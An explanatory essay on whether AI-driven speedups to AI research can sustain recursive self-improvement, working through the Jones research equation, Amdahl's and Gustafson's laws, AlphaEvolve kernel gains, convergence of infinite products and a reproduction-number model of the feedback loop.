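# Why bounded speedups cannot by themselves sustain AI self-improvement

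## Speedups, learning methods and the feedback loop in AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help with the next round. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine was hypothetical, but a partial version of the loop now runs inside the companies that build AI. According to company figures, AI systems wrote only a few percent of the approved code at the developer Anthropic in January 2025 and more than four fifths by May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a sign of how fast AI research is becoming automated.

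The loop has two steps. AI systems take on research tasks, which effectively enlarges the research workforce. That workforce then finds better software (training procedures, model designs, data, code), which yields AI systems that do more or better research on the same chips. Hardware can improve through a similar loop, but slowly, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can use an improved model almost at once. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. This restriction also simplifies the question, because if neither chips nor human researchers increase, any remaining growth has to come from the loop.

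A gain contributes to the feedback loop only if it makes the research itself more efficient, and in many current systems this happens only partly. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents improve the efficiency of training and inference (running a finished model), but the research process that produces these gains is no more efficient than before. This probably understates the benefit to research, since an agent costs less to run on a cheaper model and a laboratory can therefore afford more agents.

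### Kinds of gain

A constant-factor speedup makes a process faster by a fixed multiple, whatever the size of the job. Suppose a programmer rebuilds a mail program with the compiler's optimisation setting switched on, and everything in it runs 1.3 times as fast whether the user has a thousand messages or a million.

Now the programmer rewrites the search, which used to check messages one by one, so that it keeps a sorted index and halves the remaining range at each step. Finding a message among 1,000 takes about 10 steps instead of up to 1,000, a hundredfold gain. Among a million, it takes about 20 steps instead of up to a million, a 50,000-fold gain. A gain is scale-dependent if its multiple grows in this way with the size of the problem or the amount of compute.

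The same distinction applies to training a model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain from a new training algorithm as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If f is flat, the gain is a constant-factor speedup, and if f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent. Most of the individual changes they tested on small language models gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, which stayed about the same as the models grew. But switching from the LSTM (an older network that processes text one piece at a time) to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy performance target and by a factor of 29 at a harder one.

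A gain can improve efficiency or capability, and this is separate from whether it grows with scale. An efficiency gain lets a system do the same task with less compute or time, as when a spam filter catches the same junk with half the processor time. A capability gain lets a system do tasks it could not do before, as when a mail program starts to translate letters from Japanese, which the old version could not have done however long it ran.

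A learning method is a way of building or training a model, such as an architecture or a training objective. A spam filter that learns from counts of single words uses a different learning method from one that trains a neural network on whole messages. Rewriting the word-counting filter in a faster programming language would speed it up without changing its learning method. A new learning method can also improve efficiency, as the transformer did, by an amount that depended on scale.

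Developers can partly convert efficiency gains into capability. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, describes how a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can either match its last model with less compute or use the saved compute to train a larger model. Larger models tend to have new abilities. OpenAI mostly kept the savings when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used them for a larger model when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. More efficient inference lets a laboratory run more copies of a model, or faster ones, but does not by itself make each copy more capable. A training speedup of 1.2 times allows only a one-time increase of 1.2 times in effective training compute.

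### Three claims about the loop

Arguments about AI self-improvement often go wrong because people use the term to mean different things. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) found that some authors use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others for full autonomy. At least three claims about the pace of progress need to be kept separate.

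The weakest claim is that progress gets faster once. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a self-optimising compiler. A compiler turns source code into a program the machine can run, and an optimising compiler can process its own source code to produce a faster version of itself. Repeating the process gives no further speedup, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations. Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

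A stronger claim is that progress continues without limit. If an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the balance grows by 4% a year, with no mathematical upper limit. In a self-sustaining loop, gains likewise keep producing further gains without an upper limit while outside inputs stay fixed. The growth need not be exponential, since a balance that rose by $4,000 every year would also eventually exceed any amount.

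A stronger claim is that progress keeps accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs stay fixed, as if a bond paid a higher interest rate as its balance grew. Authors differ on how long the rise must last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the term to conditions at a given moment and think it likely that some episodes would be temporary "growth spurts". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is stricter and requires the growth rate to go on rising however advanced the technology becomes. The stricter sense is the useful one here because a growth spurt can end at a ceiling.

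"Sustaining a loop" means making the middle claim true, that progress continues without limit. Someone can accept this claim and still deny that progress accelerates. For example, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists bigger improvements from each new model as one condition for recursive self-improvement, and predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Linear progress would still have no upper limit if it never stopped.

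### The research equation

Most quantitative work on the loop starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- R is the amount of research effort at a given moment.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress. Its value depends on the units.
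- λ (lambda) describes how well simultaneous effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With effort fixed, a β of 1 means that each doubling of A halves the growth rate. A β of 0 would mean that past discoveries do not make the next percentage gain any harder.

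Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises. Many fields have kept up their pace of research only by adding people.

Automation changes R. In the simplest model of the loop, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out, AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers. Let C be the fixed stock of compute and let A measure how much research labour each unit of compute supplies. Then R = C·A, and substituting this into the equation gives

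dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, after division by A,

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

Since δ and C are constant, how the growth rate changes as the software improves depends on the exponent λ−β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises. If the two are equal, it stays constant and growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, with a threshold at r = 1.

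The ratio λ/β is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which researchers can measure before AI automates anything. Rearranging the original equation shows that A^β increases at a rate proportional to R^λ. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the total increase in A^β is in the long run proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ. A is therefore proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings λ/β doublings of A.

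Forethought's 2025 report uses a toy model to show both sides of the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two such researchers. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, going from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. In the long run these cases correspond to r of about 0.63 and about 1.7. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty only in the second.

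The meaning of r varies between papers. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both have a threshold of 1 and always fall on the same side of it, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3.

The model depends heavily on the step R = C·A, which assumes full automation, leaves out the compute that experiments need, and treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. Chan and colleagues extend the model to capability gains by counting a more capable system as proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

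The equation has a more basic limitation for judging whether a loop can sustain itself, because it puts no ceiling on A. Even with r below 1, A eventually passes every finite level, though more slowly than it would under exponential growth. If the exponent 1+λ−β is one half, for example, A grows with the square of time. The threshold at r = 1 therefore determines whether progress accelerates, while the equation assumes that progress can continue without limit. Software on fixed hardware presumably does have limits. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually for that reason, and Forethought's 2025 report puts r at zero once software reaches those limits. A loop could therefore level off later even if r is estimated to be above 1 today.

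How much the limits matter depends on the kind of gain, and views on this differ. On the bounded-speedup view, each constant-factor speedup has a ceiling, so a finite set of them applied together to one process approaches a finite total, even when researchers feed every gain back into the search. The case for learning methods is that gains from an unending stream of new ones need not level off, because each method can allow gains that earlier ones did not. The indirect-acceleration objection to the bounded-speedup view is that speedups make experiments cheaper and AI researchers more numerous, and so bring the next learning method sooner. Tadepalli holds that self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and that neither can substitute for the other.

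## Why each speedup has a ceiling

Most speedups act on one part of a program's job, and the rest takes as long as before. Suppose a mail program takes 10 seconds to start, and loading messages accounts for 6 of them. If a programmer makes the loading three times as fast, it takes 2 seconds, the other steps still take 4, and the program starts in 6 seconds, about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even if loading took no time, the other steps would still take 4 seconds, so no improvement to the loading code can make the program start more than 2.5 times as fast.

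### Amdahl's law

Set the original running time to 1, and let p be the fraction of it that an improvement affects. The unaffected part takes 1−p both before and after. If the affected part becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s. The new running time is therefore (1−p) + p/s, and the whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1−p), which it never exceeds. That is the ceiling.

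The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. Amdahl was arguing against machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production runs did data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialised system might halve this work but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. That would leave 13% to 20% of the original total, so the whole could run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors shared the rest. Amdahl also granted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and the ceiling rises if someone speeds up the remaining sequential part.

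### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a useful test case because it helped speed up the training of the language models it runs on. Language models propose changes to a program's code, automatic evaluators score the results, and an evolutionary procedure builds on the better versions (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that performs a core operation on a chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes, timing each candidate on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other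 half to check that the rule worked on shapes outside the search. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

These two figures determine p. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. Since this saving was 1% of total training time, p × 0.187 = 0.01, and p is about 5.3%. The ceiling is 1/(1−0.053), or just under 1.06, so even an infinitely fast kernel would speed up Gemini's training by less than 6%.

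"23% faster" can also mean that the time falls by 23%, in which case p is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%, and the ceiling is about 1.045. The rounding of the 1% affects the ceiling more than the choice of reading does. If the true reduction was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the ceiling on the first reading is between about 1.03 and 1.09.

Each repeat of the improvement also saves less time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes up 4.4% of training time instead of 5.3%, so a second 23% speedup would cut training time by only 0.8%.

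Single-kernel gains have since become larger. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Google's system of AI agents for writing kernels. According to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026), the system made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as the versions people had written. If the Gemini kernel had improved by that much, training would have run about 3% faster, triple the actual gain, but the ceiling would still have been just under 6%.

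Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports other, similar gains at Google. The system sped up a kernel that computes attention, the step in which a transformer relates the parts of a text to one another, by up to 32.5%. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources by reducing the number of machines that had, say, spare processors but no memory left. No scheduling rule can recover more than such mismatches waste. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip, but Novikov and colleagues note that other design tools later found the same improvement, so its net effect was probably small.

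AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The saving grows with matrix size because larger matrices are subdivided and the method applies again at each level. It is about 2% of the multiplications at size 4 and about 12% at size 4,096. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from the tiling rule, not from this algorithm.

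Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year in wider use, reports larger gains outside Google than inside it. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Inside Google, the system cut extra writes to storage in the Spanner database by 20% and the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The customers' code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in a standard test, where the company's models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This multiple also depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic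 warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

The engineers' time saved may matter more to the feedback loop than the 1%. AlphaEvolve cut the tuning of the Gemini kernel from several months of expert work to days of automated experiments. Likewise, finding better rules for what to keep in a fast memory cache took two days, when it had previously taken people months. These gains speed up research itself, but they too affect only part of the process.

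### From a program to a research process

Amdahl's law applies to any process whose parts run one after another. Imagine an AI research project that takes 100 days: 40 for writing code, 30 for experiments, 20 for the final training run and 10 for evaluating the result. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.6. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, so the ceiling on the speedup is about 1.7.

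A faster kernel has even less effect on the total time, because the kernel accounts for only part of training, which is itself only part of the total. A 1% reduction in training time takes 0.2 days off the 20-day run. If the experiments also take 1% less time, the total saving is half a day out of 100.

Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code rose. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

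How much this argument limits AI research depends on which parts of the work stay slow. If AI cannot help with 1% of the work, research can speed up at most 100 times. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 essay, used this kind of reasoning against AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research by very large factors. Defenders of the scenario replied that its AI researchers match or beat people at every research task, so AI can help with all of the work. Software can also run faster than a person thinks, which speeds up even work that cannot be divided among several workers. A follow-up essay, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, conceded that the first had misread what the scenario meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but still found the highest speedups hard to accept.

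The defenders' reply is convincing for thinking but much less so for experiments, which take time on chips however fast the researcher thinks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a hypothetical case in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. Even with 900 times as much cognitive labour, the interviews suggested that compute for experiments would be the likely bottleneck. Five opinions about an imagined situation are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and Chan and colleagues also name long training runs as a possible limit on the pace of progress. Coordination could be another limit, as Epoch AI suggests that research effort counts only up to the amount that current tools can divide among workers and recombine.

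Amdahl's formula treats the amount of work in each part as fixed, but better researchers might reduce that amount. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a defender of the bottleneck argument acknowledges that excellent choices about which experiments to run could make up for some of the lack of speed elsewhere. In the 100-day project, a researcher who needed only half the experiments would save 15 days without running any of them faster. The ceiling can therefore rise over a series of projects, but only if AI improves the choice of experiments as well as the coding.

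### How a growth spurt ends

Cunningham and colleagues build the same arithmetic into a model of the feedback loop. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes with efficiencies A1 and A2. Their compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI directly improves only the second process, and A1 stays fixed. A higher A2 raises A, which makes the AI more capable and lets it improve A2 faster. Progress may accelerate for a while, but Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why this growth spurt may end.

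One reason is that the first process eventually accounts for most of the cost. In the table, the two processes start with equal costs that add up to 1.

| Improvement in A2 | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency, A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
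| 100 times | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can never reach 2, which is Amdahl's ceiling for p = 0.5. The last column shows the effect on the loop. Its figures equal the second process's share of total resource use, e = A1/(A1+A2). As this share falls, improvements in A2 do less and less for the AI that produces them.

The model also gives the point at which acceleration stops. Let a be the percentage change in the speed of A2's improvement when A2 itself is 1% higher, and let b be the percentage change when overall efficiency is 1% higher and the AI is correspondingly more capable. With costs that add, the condition for accelerating growth in A works out as

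a + (1+b)e > 2.

If a = 0.5 and b = 3, values chosen only for illustration, e starts at 0.5, the left side is 2.5, and growth accelerates. When A2 reaches 1.67 times its starting level, e has fallen to 0.375 and the left side to 2. From then on the growth rate falls, although overall efficiency has risen by only 25%. A stronger loop, with a higher b, would postpone this point. But e tends to zero, so continued acceleration would eventually require a to exceed 2, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding figure in traditional industries is well below 1. Growth can keep accelerating if AI starts speeding up the first process too.

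The other reason is that the process AI improves can itself have little room to speed up. A kernel that runs at 50% of a chip's peak rate can at most double in speed. This limits s, whereas a neglected component limits the overall gain from any s, and the two limits combine. If the Gemini kernel was already at half of peak, the most that speeding it up could add to training speed falls from just under 6% to just under 3%. Kernels can also start much lower. Unless MaxKernel's versions do less arithmetic than the originals, an average gain of 2.32 times means that the originals ran at no more than about 43% of peak on average.

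Adding up the compute each process uses makes sense when each takes its own share, but it doesn't fit every pair of improvements. A better architecture may reduce the number of operations that training needs, while a faster kernel raises the number of operations per second, so the two gains multiply. The kernel would then speed up training by the same factor even if the architecture were neglected, and the spurt would end because the kernel's own ceiling is low.

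Which component AI helps least is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference more efficient, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. AlphaEvolve fits this pattern, since it works only on problems for which an automatic evaluator can score each attempt.

### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely keep the size fixed outside academic research. Someone who gets a more powerful machine for simulating fluid flow will usually choose a finer grid and wait about as long as before. The work that processors can share grows with the machine's power, while serial steps such as loading the program take about the same time.

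Gustafson had results to support this. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) recounts that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 for a practical program that ran more than 200 times as fast on a parallel machine as on one processor. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues ran three applications with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. By enlarging the problems along with the machine, the team achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

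If a fraction q of the running time on a parallel machine with N processors is serial, one processor would need q + (1−q)N times as long to do the same enlarged job. This ratio is the scaled speedup, and with q = 0.4% and N = 1,024 it is about 1,020.

Gustafson's law is consistent with Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) writes Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, where p is the fraction of the work that can be sped up. As the machine and the job grow, p rises towards 1, which raises the ceiling, 1/(1−p).

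Enlarging a job gets more out of a speedup when the faster part can usefully grow without the rest growing too. Training a model can meet both conditions, because a larger run tends to produce a more capable model while some of the surrounding work stays the same. Code review at Anthropic fails the second condition, since more code means more to review. Lu similarly distinguishes work where more compute keeps improving the result from work where it only produces more output.

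Doing more work in the same time does not bring the next AI model any sooner. If coding becomes ten times as fast and engineers use the time they save to write ten times as much code, the project still takes 100 days. It may produce a better model, which would help the feedback loop, but the generation time (the time for one trip round the loop) stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats the decisions that AI cannot predict as the serial part of a task. Under Liang's model, Gustafson's reply means that people can get through more routine work, but research at the frontier goes no faster. This conclusion depends on the AI not learning during the task, and Liang names continual learning as the most likely way for the model to fail.

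Enlarging the job also does not raise s. In Gustafson's argument, the parallel part could run faster with every processor added, but a kernel on a fixed set of chips cannot exceed their peak rate. If the kernel starts at half of peak, improving it can at most double training speed, even in a run so large that the kernel takes up nearly all the time.

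## Why a finite stack of speedups converges even when it is fed back

Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler speeds itself up once and then stops. In *Recursion, Magic*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says this is because an optimising compiler may make a program faster but must not change its output for any input. A compiler that optimises itself therefore runs faster but still makes the same optimisations.

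*Sustained Strong Recursion* gives numbers for the comparison with a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Their total earnings after t years are $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, a straight line that is half a percent steeper. Yudkowsky tests for a real feedback loop by imagining that an extra $10,000 falls from the sky and asking whether future earning power rises. Here it does not, because the person spends the money. The compiler fails a similar test because a faster computer makes it finish sooner but does not improve its optimisations.

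Yudkowsky also considers a compiler that runs out of time before it has searched all the possible optimisations, so a faster version searches further and finds more. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster than the original, and the speedup it finds is proportional to how much it can search. The second pass brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, because each gain allows a further gain one fifth its size. The total never exceeds 25%. Yudkowsky calls the proportionality unrealistic, but the example shows that feedback can continue forever while the total speedup approaches a limit.

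### The argument in numbered premises

Let the speed of a research process be 1 at the start, and keep the number of chips and human researchers fixed. The argument for convergence has four premises:

1. Each speedup k can multiply the speed of the process by at most a fixed factor M_k, whatever other speedups are already in place.
2. The number of speedups, N, is finite.
3. Once researchers have found a speedup, they keep using it.
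4. Feeding the extra speed back into the search changes only how soon researchers find each speedup. It adds no speedups to the list and raises none of the factors M_k.

The speed therefore never exceeds M1 × M2 × … × MN. At any moment, it is the product of the multiples that researchers have achieved so far. Each of these is at most its M_k, and speedups that nobody has found yet count as 1. Since the speed also never falls, it must approach a limit at or below M1 × M2 × … × MN. This bound does not depend on how quickly the speedups arrive.

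Suppose the list holds five speedups of 1.2 times, and finding each one takes 10 weeks of work at the original speed. Without feedback, the last one arrives in week 50. With feedback, each speedup shortens the search for the next:

| Speedup | Weeks to find it | Week it arrives | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 31.1 | 2.07 |
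| 5 | 4.8 | 35.9 | 2.49 |

Feedback brings the last of the five speedups forward by 14 weeks, to week 36. Work continues after that, but at a constant 2.49 times the original speed. If a much larger research team found all five speedups in a week, the speed would still stop at 2.49, because the list of speedups determines the limit. Feedback only changes how soon the process reaches it.

During those 36 weeks, the wait for each new speedup falls from 10 weeks to less than 5, so the process looks as if it will keep accelerating. A short record of faster and faster improvements is therefore weak evidence that they will continue. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise argues that when AI systems improve their own ability to make improvements, gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

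### Testing the premises

The words "whatever other speedups are already in place" matter because gains that engineers measure one at a time can be misleading. Suppose coding and experiments each take half of a project's time. If AI makes only one of them ten times as fast, the project runs 1.8 times as fast. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 3.3, but if both parts become ten times as fast, so does the project. This is Amdahl's law: speeding up one part increases how much the project can gain from speeding up the other. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore put the limit too low. The limit is still finite, because if no part of a project can run more than ten times as fast, neither can the whole.

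Speedups can also overlap. Two changes that remove the same wasted work together give less than the product of their separate speedups, so the upper bound still holds.

The premise that researchers keep each speedup is not always true. A kernel tuned for one model design may be useless for the next. The speed may then fall for a while and might never settle at one value, but it cannot exceed the product of all the speedups.

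The fourth premise, that feedback adds nothing to the list, is true of the compiler by construction but much less certain for AI research. The premise has some theoretical support. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys a result that a system stays within the same class of computational power if it revises itself only internally and a finite number of times. It also covers an argument by Zenil that language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they keep receiving outside signal or build symbolic models. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. However, an AI laboratory receives outside signal from its experiments, so these theorems do not show that its list of improvements is closed.

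In some plausible cases, feedback also extends the list. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, describe a coding agent that is stuck because one of its tests fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the faulty test. It can now check changes that it couldn't check before, which puts new improvements within reach even though the underlying model is the same. They argue that such a loop levels off as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. That set must grow for the loop to avoid levelling off, but growth alone is not enough, because the new gains may themselves shrink.

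The indirect-acceleration objection is that cheaper experiments lead researchers to new learning methods, so it is also an objection to the fourth premise. If cheaper experiments do this, the list in the second premise may have no end.

### Infinitely many speedups

Even an unending list of speedups can converge. Write the k-th speedup as a factor of 1 + a_k, so that a_k = 0.2 for a speedup of 1.2 times. The total multiple is then the infinite product

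(1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)(1 + a_3) …

If every a_k is positive, this product is finite exactly when the sum a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … is finite. UC San Diego's lecture notes *Infinite Products* prove this with logarithms. When a is small, log(1 + a) is almost equal to a, so the logarithm of the product and the sum of the a_k either both stay finite or both grow without limit.

The product of the factors (1 + a) is at least 1 plus the sum of the values of a, as multiplying out the brackets shows. It is at most e raised to the power of that sum, because 1 + a is never more than e^a.

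Suppose first that a_k = 1/2^k, so the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. Their sum is 1, which puts the product between 2 and 2.72. *Decimal expansion of Product_{k>=1} (1 + 1/2^k)* (Cloitre, 2003) gives the value as 2.384. Even with infinitely many of these speedups, a process never exceeds about 2.38 times its original speed.

Now suppose a_k = 1/k, so the gains are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. The product is 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 × …, in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. After n speedups the process is n + 1 times as fast as at the start, so its speed grows without limit as n increases.

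The table compares the two lists with feedback, again assuming that each speedup takes 10 weeks of work at the original speed.

| Speedups found | Speed if a_k = 1/2^k | Week | Speed if a_k = 1/k | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 31 | 6 | 23 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 52 | 11 | 29 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 430 | 101 | 52 |

Feedback affects the two lists very differently. On the converging list, researchers eventually find a speedup every 4.2 weeks instead of every 10, but each one adds almost nothing. On the other list, the speed would rise by 1 every 10 weeks without feedback. Feedback turns this linear growth into exponential growth, as reinvesting the interest on a bond does, and the speed soon doubles about every 7 weeks.

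The gains shrink towards zero on both lists, so diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling. A ceiling requires the gains to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

The convergence argument depends on the list of speedups being finite or its gains shrinking quickly, not on any one speedup being small. Suppose researchers had an unlimited supply of 1% speedups, each taking 10 weeks of work at the original speed. If each speedup also accelerated the work on the next, the waiting times would add up to 1,010 weeks, and the speed would pass every finite level before then. No physical process can do this, so in practice the supply must run out, the gains must shrink, or some step must take time however fast the research runs. Ten speedups of 10 times each, by contrast, would multiply the speed by ten billion, after which it would stop rising.

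A program that is free to change any of its own rules has an open-ended list of possible changes, but it can still run out of useful ones. Douglas Lenat built EURISKO in the 1980s to work with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could rewrite these, including its heuristics for inventing heuristics. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky recounts that EURISKO nevertheless "ran out of steam" because its self-improvements led to too few new ones, even with Lenat helping to prune its heuristics. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked the abstract knowledge needed to search well, an explanation that may not apply to current AI systems.

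### Burtsev's reproduction number

The time-limited compiler levels off because each gain leads to a further gain only one fifth as large. This ratio is similar to the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is how many people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows while this number is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI research.

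The model measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become at the same quality. Each halving of the cost raises x by about 0.7. Leaving aside delays, x grows according to

dx/dt = b f(x) e^Φ(x)

- b is the baseline research rate, which depends on things like staff and funding. (Burtsev's own letter for it is r, but it has nothing to do with the returns to research.)
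- f(x) describes how productive direct research is at capability x. It falls as the easier improvements run out, and σ (sigma) is its proportional fall per unit of x.
- Φ (phi) describes the help that AI gives to research. It rises by χa per unit of x. Here a is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of this that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system.

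The reproduction number is

χa / σ.

Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3%, but half of this gain is lost because people cannot review all of the AI's work, leaving 1.5%. If the same improvement makes further progress 1% harder by using up easy ideas, the reproduction number is 1.5 and the improvement's effect grows. If it makes further progress 2% harder, the number is 0.75 and the effect dies away.

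The baseline research rate b does not appear in this ratio. The logarithm of the speed of progress is ln b + ln f(x) + Φ(x). As capability x rises, ln b stays the same, ln f(x) falls at the rate σ and Φ(x) rises at the rate χa. Progress therefore speeds up if χa is larger than σ, whatever the value of b. A laboratory that doubles its staff gets the benefits of better AI twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast. More resources could still change the ratio indirectly, for instance if a laboratory spent them on testing and so raised χ.

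For the same reason, fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Burtsev points out that a well-funded laboratory can advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, and that a loop whose number is just above 1 may amplify gains too slowly for anyone to notice.

The reproduction number is closely related to the returns to research. If x is the logarithm of software quality A in the simplest research equation, then σ = β and χa = λ, so χa/σ = λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a similar threshold.

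Burtsev also includes the generation time, the delay before an improvement helps to produce the next one. In each generation, a small gain can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, no matter how high the baseline rate is. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, the gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months.

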